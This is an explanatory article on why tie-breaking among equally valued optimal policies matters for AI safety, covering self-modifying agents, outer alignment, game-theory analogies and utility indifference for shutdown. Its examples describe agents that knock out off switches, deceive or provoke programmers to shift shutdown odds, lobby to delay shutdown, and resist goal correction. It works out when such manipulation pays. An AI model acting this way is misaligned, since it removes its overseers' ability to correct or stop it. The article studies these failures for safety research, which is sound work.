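# How tie-breaking among equally valued actions decides whether an AI system is safe

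## Optimal policies, ties and tie-breaking rules

Tie-breaking is the selection of one option from several that an objective ranks equally. Designers of AI systems usually state an objective as a number for the system to maximize, such as points in a game or a score that predicts how human raters would judge an answer. Such a number omits most facts about the world, so two courses of action can earn the same score even if only one leaves people able to switch the system off. Something other than the objective then determines which course the system takes, and it may be as trivial as the order in which a programmer listed the options.

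### Reward, value and the optimal policy

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of its online introduction to the subject, gives the standard definitions. An agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes one of the available actions. It receives a reward, a number that rates how good or bad the current state is. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Many versions of the return multiply each reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less.

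A policy is the rule by which the agent acts. A deterministic policy names one action for each situation, and a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. Since chance can enter through the policy or through the surroundings, the same policy may lead to many different runs. Its expected value, written J(π) for a policy π, is the average return over those runs, with likelier runs counting for more. An optimal policy, π*, is one whose expected value no other policy exceeds:

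π* = arg max J(π)

The maximum of J is a single number, while the arg max is the set of policies that reach it, which may contain one policy or infinitely many. The equals sign in the formula is therefore slightly imprecise. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a mathematical study of how AI systems with flawed objectives could cause disasters, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write instead that the agent's policy is a member of the arg max, and they warn that "there might be ties". OpenAI likewise notes that when several actions maximise expected return, all of them are optimal, and an optimal policy may select among them at random.

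An agent has to choose one action even when several are tied, so every working system has a tie-breaking rule in addition to its objective. This rule is whatever picks one of the tied options, whether or not anybody designed it.

### A robot with three routes

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a warehouse in three ways. Its objective counts only the parcel and the time of arrival.

| Route | Value under the objective | Off switch afterwards |
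|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | working |
| B | 10 | knocked out, because the robot drives through its cable |
| C | 9 | working |

Let p be the probability that the robot takes route A and q the probability that it takes route B, which leaves 1 − p − q for route C. The expected value of its policy is 10p + 10q + 9(1 − p − q), or 9 + p + q. This reaches its maximum of 10 whenever p + q = 1, so always taking A is optimal, as is always taking B or any mixture of the two. The chance that the robot destroys its off switch can therefore be anything from 0 to 1 without lowering the expected value. At least one optimal policy is safe, but not all of them are. Route C gives no protection, because a maximiser never takes it.

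Real control problems contain ties of the same kind. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that must keep costs low while staying safe with at least a stated probability. In the ordinary formulation, if unsafe runs have low costs, the controller sometimes selects inputs that lead to failure because they reduce its overall cost. The paper therefore counts only the cost of safe runs. In its one-step example, input 0 costs nothing and always ends unsafely, while input 1 costs 1 and ends safely half the time. The controller must be safe with probability at least 25%.

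Under the ordinary formulation, the only optimal policy is to choose between the inputs by tossing a fair coin. Its average cost is 0.5, and it is safe 25% of the time. The new formulation gives each run a weight between 0 and 1, with unsafe runs getting 0, and multiplies both the run's cost and its contribution to the safety requirement by that weight. The coin-tossing policy, with full weight on its safe runs, now scores 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. A policy that always uses input 1, with weight ½ on its safe runs, also scores 0.5 × ½ × 1 = 0.25. Both meet the requirement, and every policy between them ties with them, even though the second policy is safe 50% of the time and the first only 25%. The new objective removes the advantage of failing on purpose, but in this example it doesn't favor the safer controller.

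Marklund and colleagues need a definite policy for their proofs, so they number every distribution of outcomes that a policy could bring about and choose the tied distribution with the lowest number. If several policies produce that distribution, they choose the policy with the lowest number. The numbering is arbitrary, so in the robot example a rule like this could select either A or B, depending on which action's outcome comes earlier in the list. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020), which presents a design for agents that accept correction, uses an operator named "pickargmax" that returns one of the maximising actions "in a way that is left undefined". A safety proof for such an agent therefore has to hold for whichever action the operator returns. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which examines agents that learn their goals from a human, raises the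 difficulty as an objection to keeping an agent precisely indifferent to shutdown, because the action the agent selects "will often be undefined".

The cleanest solution is to prove that safe and unsafe actions never tie. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for its own setting. It rates each action by its value under the worst possible disturbance. The best action that keeps the system in its safe region then rates higher than the best action that leaves the region by at least κ − 2ε, where κ is a fixed margin and ε is the slack in the estimated values. With κ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.8. The tie-breaking rule cannot affect safety as long as the estimates are good enough to keep ε below half of κ, which makes the gap positive.

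### Four cases that look alike

People use "tie" loosely for situations that behave differently when somebody improves an option slightly, or when the agent optimises harder by searching or training longer on the same objective.

Routes A and B are an **exact tie** because the objective gives them the same value. The agent is indifferent between them, and more optimisation cannot separate them. Exact ties are fragile because any small improvement to one option makes the agent prefer it. Suppose the robot's objective has a discount factor of 0.99 and the reward for A arrives one step later than for B. Then A is worth 9.9, B is still worth 10, and the robot takes B and knocks out its switch every time.

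A simulation by Holtman shows that a small change in production can decide whether an agent meddles with a button that people use to control it. The agent runs a car factory, and people can press the button to make it stop building petrol cars. Holtman corrects the reward so that the agent neither gains nor loses from the press itself, then lets the agent press or disable the button at the third time step, with some effect on that step's car production. The simulator prints every optimal course of action instead of picking one. When meddling cuts production by 1% or 2%, the only optimal course is to leave the button alone. When meddling has no effect on production, leaving the button alone, pressing it and disabling it are all optimal. When meddling raises production by 1%, leaving the button alone is no longer optimal. Holtman advises making sure that the agent loses something by reaching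 the button, so that an exact tie never occurs.

A **preferential gap** is a lack of preference between two options that persists when one of them is slightly improved. For example, someone may be unable to rank a career as a judge against a career as a cellist, and still be unable to if the judge's salary rises by $500 a year, even though they prefer the better-paid judgeship to the worse-paid one. These preferences cannot be represented by giving each option a single number. The cellist's career would need the same number as each judgeship, so the two judgeships would have equal numbers and neither would be better. An agent that simply maximises one number therefore has no preferential gaps. An agent that has them will not lose them through more calculation, because it has no common scale on which to compare the options. Preferential gaps are attractive for safety because a small gain would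 not lead such an agent to avoid shutdown.

In a **near tie**, one option is better, but by less than the optimiser can detect. Suppose route A is worth 10 and route B is worth 10.001, and the robot estimates both by averaging simulated trips whose results have a standard deviation of 1. After 100 trips on each route, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.14, more than a hundred times the true difference, so luck largely decides which route looks better. After eight million trips on each route, the standard error is 0.0005, and the robot will nearly always identify B as better. Of the four cases, this is the only one that more optimisation reliably removes. But here B is the route that destroys the off switch, so more optimisation takes the robot from choosing the unsafe route about half the time to choosing it almost every time.

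The last case requires some background on how engineers make models. Engineers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, step by step until its outputs score well on a set of examples or tasks. They fine-tune it by continuing this adjustment on a narrower set of examples after the main training. A random seed is the number from which the software generates a run's random choices, such as the model's initial weights and the order of the examples. Engineers set the seed to a fixed value so that another run can repeat those choices.

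A **training tie** occurs when two models score the same on the training and test data but behave differently elsewhere. For example, engineers might train two route planners on the same 10,000 warehouse maps, changing only the random seed, and find that both plan a good route on 98% of the test maps. Every cable in the training and test maps is red. One planner has learned to avoid cables and the other has learned to avoid red things. In a building where the cable to the off switch is grey, the first planner's route goes around the cable and the second's goes through it. Researchers call the underlying condition underspecification, which means that several solutions fit the data but differ in ways that matter.

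Longer training on the same maps does not reliably help with this. Two models with equal test scores may still differ slightly in the finer measure that training adjusts, and further training can act on that difference, but there is no reason for it to favor cables over redness. A handful of maps with grey cables would add the information needed to separate the planners at once, but somebody has to know that this information is missing.

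### Picking and choosing

In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser call acting on a tie "picking" and distinguish it from choosing. People choose when their taking one alternative is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them", a definition that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes from the paper in *Picking vs. Choosing*. They pick when they are indifferent between the alternatives and take one anyway. For example, a shopper facing a shelf of identical soup cans has a reason to take a can but no reason to take any particular one.

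Decision theory had paid little attention to this. An abstract in *Rationality, Choice, and Morality* (1978), the Winter 1977 issue of Social Research, which Morgenbesser edited, criticizes formal accounts for introducing indifference to make a ranking of options complete and then usually not discussing it further. Ullmann-Margalit later held in *Opting* that the prevailing theory fits mostly medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very large ones each need separate treatment.

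According to *The Concept of Picking*, an agent whose reasons fail to single out one option has to fall back on "a causal process unrelated to reasons". This might be the reach of a shopper's arm, or the order of a list or a rounding error in software. Sunstein thinks well of picking, which is easier and simpler than choosing, and this seems right for soup because the cans are alike in everything that anyone cares about. The robot's routes, however, are alike only in what its objective measures. Its owners have an excellent reason to prefer A to B, but the objective leaves it out, so the robot picks between the routes when its owners would have chosen A.

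Tossing a coin also doesn't spare designers from picking altogether. According to a lecture on decisions by lottery, published by the Tanner Lectures (2024), someone must first match the lottery's possible results to the possible actions. Another lottery could do the matching, but its results would need matching too, so at some stage a person has to pick. In the robot's case, someone has to decide that heads means A. With a fair coin, the labels don't affect the odds, but if the robot meets the same tie on every delivery, the chance that its off switch still works after ten deliveries is only 1 in 1,024.

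## "Some optimal policy is safe" and "every optimal policy is safe"

The warehouse robot has an optimal policy that leaves its off switch alone. A designer could prove this and put it in a safety report. The robot could still drive through the cable on its first trip, because the proof concerns a policy that it might not follow.

Let Π\* be the set of optimal policies and S the set of policies that meet the designer's standard of safety. Let τ be the tie-breaking rule, which picks the policy τ(Π\*). Three claims about these are easy to confuse.

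| Claim | In symbols | For the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weak safety claim: at least one optimal policy is safe | Π\* ∩ S ≠ ∅ | True, because always taking route A is optimal |
| Selection claim: the policy that the tie-breaking rule picks is safe | τ(Π\*) ∈ S | Depends on the rule |
| Strong safety claim: every optimal policy is safe | Π\* ⊆ S | False, because always taking route B is optimal |

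If an optimal policy exists, the strong claim implies the selection claim, because the rule can only pick from Π\*. The selection claim implies the weak claim, because the policy the rule picks is then a safe optimal policy. Neither converse holds in general, but all three claims are equivalent if there is only one optimal policy.

The condition that an optimal policy exists is important. Suppose an agent names a positive whole number n and receives a reward of 1 − 1/n. It can always do better by naming a larger number, so it has no optimal policy. "Every optimal policy is safe" is then true only because there are none, and we can't use it to predict what the agent will do.

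The claims also require different proofs. One example of a safe optimal policy proves the weak claim. Proving the strong claim requires showing that no unsafe policy is optimal, usually by showing how to improve on each one. The selection claim may be easier to prove than the strong claim, but it depends on details that safety proofs rarely cover. For example, a software update that reorders a list of actions could make it false without changing the objective.

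### How the risk accumulates

An agent that faces ten separate two-way ties, each between a safe and an unsafe option, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 optimal deterministic policies, and only one of them is safe throughout. The claim that some optimal policy is safe is therefore true, but if the agent breaks each tie with an independent coin toss, its chance of staying safe is 1 in 1,024, the same as for the robot's off switch over ten deliveries.

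More generally, if each of n independent ties goes wrong with probability q, the chance that none does is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1%, that chance falls just below one half after 69 ties and to about 4 in 100,000 after a thousand. To keep the total risk over a thousand ties at 1%, a designer would need q to be about 1 in 100,000.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that ties are broken independently. Software that always takes the first action in a list may break all ten ties the same way. If nobody knows whether the safe actions come first, and both orders are equally likely, the chance of getting through safely is 1 in 2. The expected number of unsafe choices is still five, but the system now makes either ten or none. A consistent rule is also easier to test, since one trial may show how the system will break the other nine ties, which one coin toss can't do.

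### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove claims of both the weak and the strong kind about agents that can change their own programs. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other names the policy that the agent will follow at the next step. An agent that doesn't modify itself keeps naming its current policy. In a second version, the agent can instead replace its utility function, which scores each moment. The agent tries to maximize the discounted total of these scores.

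The theorems share an assumption called modification independence. Given the same history of worldly actions and observations, a rewrite alone doesn't change what the agent expects to observe next or how its utility function scores the history. The agent is therefore not penalized for rewriting itself, and a rewrite matters only through what the agent does afterwards. Whether the agent takes those later actions into account depends on how its designers define value.

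Everitt and colleagues describe a chess agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. Submitting a certain command would replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent would win its next game with probability 0.6 if it kept its goal. After the replacement, every move would score the same, so its play would depend entirely on tie-breaking. Suppose it would then win with probability 0.1. Ignoring discounting, the three kinds of agent in the paper would value the options as follows.

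| Agent | Scores the future with | Assumes future moves come from | Keep the goal | Replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future utility function | Current or future policy | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | The current utility function | Current policy | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | The current utility function | Future policy | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal because it prefers the result, so tie-breaking does not affect its choice. The ignorant agent has an exact tie, because changing only the rewrite in one of its actions leaves the value it calculates unchanged. Theorem 15 proves this in general, with the further assumption that the agent's policy and every policy it could switch to ignore past rewrites. Such an agent has no incentive to rewrite itself, but it may do so anyway and end up with a policy that damages its own circuits.

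For this agent, only the weak claim is true. In 2012 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proved that some optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues later pointed out that his statement also holds for ignorant agents, so it covers an agent that might wreck itself by accident. Hibbard also assumed that the optimal policy modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. This assumption is a tie-breaking rule, and an agent built without it may behave differently.

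Theorem 20 also makes a weak claim, that a realistic agent has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself. The proof takes a policy that would be optimal if self-modification were impossible and adds an instruction to keep using it. The resulting policy is optimal because self-modification allows no behavior in the world that a fixed policy couldn't produce. Theorem 21 addresses the possibility that the agent has no name for its optimal policy and so cannot select it. These results are needed because the agent may have infinitely many rewrites to choose from, which leaves open whether a best one exists. Without them, a statement about all optimal policies might be true only because there were none.

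Theorem 16, the strong claim, assumes modification independence and a realistic agent whose initial policy is optimal. It shows that however the agent later modifies itself, each action it takes is worth as much, by its original utility function, as the action its original policy would have taken. The agent gives every observation some positive probability, so switching to a policy that would act worse after even one observation has a lower expected value today, and an optimal agent won't do it. The argument doesn't depend on how ties are broken. Everitt and colleagues consider the strong claim more relevant to safety, because designers want to know that "things cannot go wrong rather than things can go right".

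The paper calls these optimal policies only "essentially" non-modifying. The theorem applies to situations that the agent actually reaches, so a later policy could act badly in others. The theorem also shows that the policies have equal value, not that they behave the same way. If the warehouse robot were a realistic agent, it could rewrite itself from a policy that takes route A into one that takes route B, because both are worth 10.

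If the original utility function turns out to be a mistake, the agent will resist its designers' attempts to change it, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. The strong claim they proved about goal preservation is therefore partly bad news for anyone who wants a corrigible agent, which is one that accepts correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating people.

### Definitions of outer alignment

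The choice between "some" and "every" also appears in the definition of outer alignment, which concerns whether designers train a model on a good objective. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger calls an objective outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it, with perfect training and infinite data, are intent aligned. A model is intent aligned if the optimal policy for the objective it appears to pursue would avoid actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic.

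The word "all" makes this a strong claim about models. But the definition of intent alignment refers to "the optimal policy", as if there were only one. If the objective that a model appears to pursue also has several optimal policies, the definition must cover all of them to determine whether the model is intent-aligned.

One objection is that a model could score perfectly by memorization, since it receives only a finite number of examples and a table could store the right answer to each. Such a table doesn't seem intent aligned. If it isn't, no objective can be outer aligned, because for any objective there is a table that performs optimally without being intent aligned.

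Hubinger replies that, to be optimal, a model has to give the best answer to every input it is ever actually given, including after its release. He doesn't require this for every input it could conceivably receive, which would be harder to define. A table of only the training answers therefore stops being optimal as soon as a user asks something new.

This reply rules out the ordinary memorizer, but not a much larger table that happens to contain the right answer to every question anyone will ever ask. That table is optimal by Hubinger's standard, and it does no harm as long as the right answers are harmless, because nobody will ever ask the questions it answers arbitrarily. So the reply seems good enough for practical purposes, though it is unclear whether the table counts as intent aligned, since the definition relies on inferring a model's objective from its behavior and a table could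 fit many objectives.

Under another definition, from online discussion, a reinforcement learning objective is outer aligned if some aligned policy gets a higher average reward on the training distribution than any unaligned policy. This is as strong as requiring every optimal policy to be aligned, even though it mentions only one aligned policy. If an unaligned policy were optimal, no aligned policy could score above it. Conversely, if an optimal policy exists and every optimal policy is aligned, any of them scores above every unaligned policy.

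The definitions differ in where they measure performance. In the warehouse example, one route planner avoids cables and the other avoids only red things, and they tie on maps where every cable is red. If the planner that avoids red things counts as unaligned, the objective fails the test based on the training distribution, however good the other planner is. Under Hubinger's definition, performance in a building with a grey cable counts if the planner is ever used there. If the objective penalizes cutting cables, the planner that avoids red things would then lose points and no longer be optimal.

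Neither definition requires safe policies to outscore unsafe ones by any minimum margin. If route A were worth 10 and route B 9.999, every optimal policy would be safe, but training that stopped a thousandth short of the optimum could produce a robot that takes B. For real systems, a more useful claim is that every policy within ε of the best score is safe, where ε is at least as large as the amount by which training falls short of that score.

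### The same distinction in economics

Economists face this problem in Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses its own best response. The follower may have several best responses that lead to very different outcomes for the leader. Designers of AI systems are in roughly the leader's position, since they fix an objective that the system then optimizes.

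*Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes two standard ways to handle ties among the follower's best responses. The optimistic approach lets the leader choose among them, which shows what the leader could get if ties went well, much like the claim that some optimal policy is safe. The pessimistic approach treats the follower as an adversary when breaking ties, which shows what the leader is guaranteed however they are broken, much like the claim that every optimal policy is safe. Minimax regret is a similarly cautious rule that picks the option whose worst possible shortfall is smallest.

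*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) includes a small game that shows how much can depend on how the follower breaks ties. The leader chooses a or b, and the follower chooses c or d. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays b** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose the leader commits to playing a with probability p and b otherwise. The follower gets p from c and 1 − p from d, so it prefers d when p is below one half and c when p is above one half. The leader gets 2 + p if the follower plays d, but only p if it plays c.

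| Probability of a | Follower's best response | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | d | 2.49 |
| 0.50 | c and d tie | 2.5 or 0.5 |
| 0.51 | c | 0.51 |

The optimistic solution is to commit to 0.50 and expect 2.5. If the follower breaks the tie the other way, the leader gets a fifth of that. By committing to 0.49, the leader gives up 0.01 and no longer depends on how the follower breaks ties. Korzhyk and colleagues defend the optimistic assumption because it makes the optimal solution well defined, and because the leader can generally adjust its strategy slightly to make the follower strictly prefer the action the leader wants. Without the assumption, this game has no best commitment, because 0.499 beats 0.49, 0.4999 beats 0.499, and so on.

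*Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) treats the optimistic and pessimistic assumptions as extremes and proposes a probability of cooperation, θ, for the cases between them. This corresponds to the selection claim when the tie-breaking rule is random. At a commitment of 0.50, the leader's expected payoff is 2.5θ + 0.5(1 − θ), or 0.5 + 2θ. If the follower tosses a fair coin, the leader's expected payoff is 1.5. The tie is better for the leader than the safe 2.49 only if θ exceeds 0.995.

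Slight adjustments don't always work. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, study games in which a defender assigns patrols and an attacker then picks a target. The systems that scheduled security at Los Angeles airport and assigned US air marshals to flights use the optimistic assumption. In one example, the defender has a single patrol that can follow any of four schedules, each covering a fixed set of targets. The optimistic solution mixes three schedules equally and gives the defender a payoff of −1/3 if the attacker breaks a tie by choosing the second target. But every small change to the mix makes the attacker strictly prefer a different target, and the best payoff the defender can secure that way is close to −2/3. Splitting the patrol about evenly between the first and fourth schedules secures almost −1/2. The optimistic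 calculation therefore overestimates the defender's payoff and selects the wrong strategy.

Some ties remain however the defender patrols. Guo and colleagues call two targets identical if they give the attacker the same payoff whatever the defender does. The defender may care strongly which one is attacked but cannot steer the attacker from one to the other. The robot's designers have the same problem with routes A and B. Whatever value they give a parcel or a minute, the routes will tie until the objective includes something about the switch.

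Mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for auctions, votes and markets, makes a similar distinction. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own, and the same rules may have several. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* explains that inferior equilibria may exist even if one equilibrium achieves the best outcome, and that Eric Maskin gave the first general solution to this problem in 1977. Partial implementation requires at least one equilibrium to produce the intended outcome, while full implementation, as defined in *Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (2021), requires every equilibrium to do so.

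When several outcomes are acceptable, full implementation has two parts, which *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) calls existence and uniqueness. Existence means that each socially optimal outcome has an equilibrium that supports it, and uniqueness means that every equilibrium produces a socially optimal outcome. The strong safety claim resembles only uniqueness, because designers need to rule out unsafe optimal policies but don't need every safe policy to be optimal.

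The analogy is imperfect because several equilibria can exist without anyone being indifferent. Drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and either way each driver strictly prefers to do what the others do. But the economics gives some idea of what the stronger guarantee requires. Maskin found that only goals with a property called monotonicity can be fully implemented in Nash equilibrium, the standard kind, and Holden, Kartik and Tercieux call this property fairly demanding. Under monotonicity, an outcome that is right in one situation must still be right in any other situation where it hasn't fallen in anyone's ranking relative to the alternatives.

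Some of the mechanisms that rule out bad equilibria are also rather artificial. According to *Price & Choose* (2022), several well-known proposals rely on unbounded sets of messages and on integer games, in which participants compete to name the highest number. The paper offers a simpler mechanism in which participants take turns setting prices for one another, but it needs monetary transfers and a different notion of equilibrium.

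### Are exact ties too rare to matter?

There is a serious mathematical reason to think that exact ties almost never occur. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that receive a reward for each state they are in. Each policy has a visit distribution f, which lists the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted. If r is the list of rewards, the policy's value is f · r, found by multiplying each state's discounted visits by its reward and adding the results.

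Two policies with visit distributions f and g tie only if (f − g) · r = 0. If f and g differ, the rewards r that satisfy this equation form a set of lower dimension than the space of possible rewards, like a line on a sheet of paper. A reward drawn from a continuous distribution falls in that set with probability zero. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many pairs of deterministic policies, so the probability that any pair with different visit distributions ties is also zero. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) includes a lemma that the optimal visit distribution is almost always unique under any continuous reward distribution. The simplest exception is a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal.

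This assumes that every state has its own randomly drawn reward. If real objectives were like that, the weak and strong claims would nearly always agree, at least where safety depends only on which states an agent visits. The warehouse robot would have one reward for "parcel delivered at noon, switch working" and a separately drawn one for "parcel delivered at noon, switch broken". But its designers wrote an objective about parcels and arrival times, so both states get the same reward. Such an objective has probability zero in Turner's lottery, but people normally write one when they leave something out.

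Designers also create ties on purpose. For example, utility indifference adjusts an agent's reward so that the agent values being shut down as much as continuing to run.

Limited precision creates more ties. bfloat16, a number format common in AI training, has no values between 10 and 10.0625, so it stores both 10 and 10.001 as 10. Ratings are coarser still. If two answers were each given one to five stars at random, they would tie a fifth of the time. If a chess program receives 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, with no discounting, all the moves that guarantee a win are tied.

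Optimization can produce a tie even when payoffs are drawn at random. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) fixes the follower's payoffs in a Stackelberg game and draws the leader's from any continuous distribution. With probability one, the leader has a single best commitment under the optimistic assumption that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. If that commitment involves randomizing, the follower almost surely has another best response that leaves the leader worse off.

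The game with the 0.50 commitment shows why. As long as the follower plays d, the leader gains by playing a more often, so it raises p to the exact point where the follower stops preferring d. A randomly chosen commitment would almost never land there. AI designers could reach a similar point if they tuned an objective to get as much work as possible from an agent while it still accepted shutdown. They would tend to stop right where the agent was about to prefer resisting.

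This is compatible with an older result that seems to make such ties harmless. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) found that the leader's possible payoffs form an interval, which shrinks to a single value in generic games (those without special coincidences among the payoffs). The leader can get as close as it likes to the optimistic value by moving slightly away from the tie, as in the move from 0.50 to 0.49. It does have to move, though, and Bulinski and colleagues warn that staying too close to the tie leaves the leader exposed to a follower that makes small mistakes.

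Random rewards also often produce near ties. If two options have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that they differ by less than 0.01 is about 2%. Among a hundred independent pairs, the chance of at least one near tie is about 87%.

Eliminating ties would not necessarily make an AI system safer. Turner and colleagues prove that, in many environments where someone can shut the agent down, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. Suppose an agent maximizes its long-run average reward and can either accept shutdown or settle permanently in one of nine other states. If the rewards for all ten final states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, shutdown is the best of them only 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, the agent strictly prefers to avoid shutdown and has no tie to break.

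## Agents built to be indifferent to their off switch

Utility indifference makes shutting down worth as much to an agent as carrying on, which can remove the agent's reason to resist being switched off. But it can also make the agent indifferent to things its designers care about a great deal.

### The shutdown problem

The standard statement of the problem comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. In their model, an agent takes an action, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent then takes a second action. The programmers have written a normal utility function, U_N, which is their first attempt at stating what they want and may contain mistakes. They also have a function U_S that rewards safe shutdown. The task is to combine the two into one utility function that meets five conditions, or desiderata:

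1. After a press, the agent has an incentive to shut down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. The agent has an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

A simple program is easy to stop, but stopping an agent becomes difficult once it is capable enough to consider disabling its shutdown code, deceiving its programmers or building helpers that have no shutdown button. Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties for such behavior would work, because the agent would then have a reason to look for forms of manipulation the penalties don't cover. They treat the button as a toy model of correction in general, not as something to install on a real machine.

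The philosopher Elliott Thornley's later list of requirements asks for agents that shut down when the button is pressed and that try neither to prevent nor to cause a press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because encouraging shutdown may be right when an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. This change matters for ties because the bans on preventing and causing a press together push designers to make the agent value being pressed and not being pressed exactly equally.

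### A fixed reward for shutting down

The simplest approach is to give the agent a fixed reward, c, for shutting down when someone presses the off button. Suppose the agent's ordinary plan is worth 100 if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent could deceive the programmers, which lowers the chance to 10%, or provoke them, which raises it to 90%. Either trick reduces its reward by 1.

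| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Leave the programmers alone | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5c = 50 + 0.5c |
| Deceive them | 0.9 × 99 + 0.1c = 89.1 + 0.1c |
| Provoke them | 0.1 × 99 + 0.9c = 9.9 + 0.9c |

Deception has the highest value if c is below 97.75, and provocation does if c is above 100.25. Soares and colleagues prove that both results hold in general. They consider the second potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do something harmful to make its programmers press it.

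When c is between the two thresholds, the agent leaves the programmers alone, but the range depends on how much utility the agent loses by manipulating them. If it loses 0.1 instead of 1, the range narrows to between 99.775 and 100.025. If it loses nothing, only c = 100 gives it no incentive to manipulate them, and at that value all three plans tie.

The shutdown value that makes an agent indifferent also changes with the agent's prospects. An indifferent agent that wins the lottery expects more from continuing to run, so it gains a reason to prevent shutdown. If its prospects get worse, it gains a reason to cause shutdown.

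Holtman shows the same balance in the simulated car factory. The agent values each petrol car at 2 before people press the button and at −2 afterwards. It values each electric car at 1 throughout. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of the sixth time step. In each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby for an earlier or later press. If lobbying has any effect, the agent lobbies for delay. When one act of lobbying can move the press by 1.5 steps or more, the agent postpones the press for the factory's whole lifetime of 25 steps.

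Holtman then varies the value of an electric car after the press. At 2.0, electric cars after the press are worth as much as petrol cars before it, and the agent stops lobbying. At 1.5 it lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. Since the agent gives up a car to lobby, values very close to 2.0 would probably have worked too. But designers would still have to find a value that works before starting the agent. If people chose the value only when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby over that choice.

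### The correction term

Alternatively, the agent can calculate the balance itself. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced this idea with a story about an AI that people can blow up if it turns against them. Ordinarily, the AI would first take control of the explosives or the person holding the detonator. Armstrong expected that an AI indifferent to being blown up would most likely skip this step, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail.

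That is an assumption about how the AI would choose between plans of equal value. It holds if taking the explosives adds some risk of failure, but if the extra step has no downside and is certain to work, the plans tie. According to a comment in the forum discussion *What is the mathematical implementation of indifference?*, the algorithm that breaks ties determines whether the AI gets itself destroyed.

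Soares and colleagues adapt Armstrong's idea to their button. If nobody presses it, the agent receives U_N. If somebody does, it receives U_S plus a correction, f(a), that depends on its first action, a. They choose the correction so that the agent expects the same utility either way:

E[U_N | no press; a] = E[U_S | press; a] + f(a)

Here E[U_N | no press; a] is the average of U_N over the cases in which the agent takes action a and nobody presses the button. Rearranging gives

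f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

The first part is a bonus that compensates the agent for what it would have achieved if no one had pressed the off switch. The second part is a penalty that takes away what the agent expects to gain from shutting down.

Now let p be the chance of a press after action a. The agent's expected utility is

E[U; a] = (1 − p) E[U_N | no press; a] + p (E[U_S | press; a] + f(a))

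By the choice of f(a), the last bracket equals E[U_N | no press; a]. The two terms therefore add up to

E[U; a] = E[U_N | no press; a]

The chance p has dropped out, as the designers intended, so the agent won't give up anything just to change it. But U_S has dropped out too, so the agent ranks its first actions without regard to how well it will be able to shut down.

The agent still obeys the button, because f(a) is fixed by the time of its second action, and adding the same number to every option doesn't change which is best. Before that, it acts just like an agent that maximizes U_N and believes nobody will press the button. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this effect "effective disbelief" and notes that an advantage of such methods is that they work even when designers don't fully understand the agent's reward.

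The same technique can apply to changes in an agent's values. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines an agent that gives a probability of one half to cakes being good and one half to deaths being good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it knows that if it asks for guidance, the answer will be "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. Not asking leads to three deaths, each worth 0.5, for a total of 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. An indifferent agent would maximize one utility function before a change of values and another afterwards, and would gain nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

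Some learning algorithms are close to indifferent to being interrupted, even without any correction. Arbital's online reference article *Utility indifference* gives the example of Q-learning, in which an agent rates each state by the best state it could reach next. If people interrupt the agent by forcing it to do nothing, it still rates the state as if it could have taken its best action, so it doesn't learn to avoid interruptions. Agents that use a similar algorithm, SARSA, rate states by the rewards they actually go on to receive, so they may learn to avoid interruptions.

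### Two designs for machine controls

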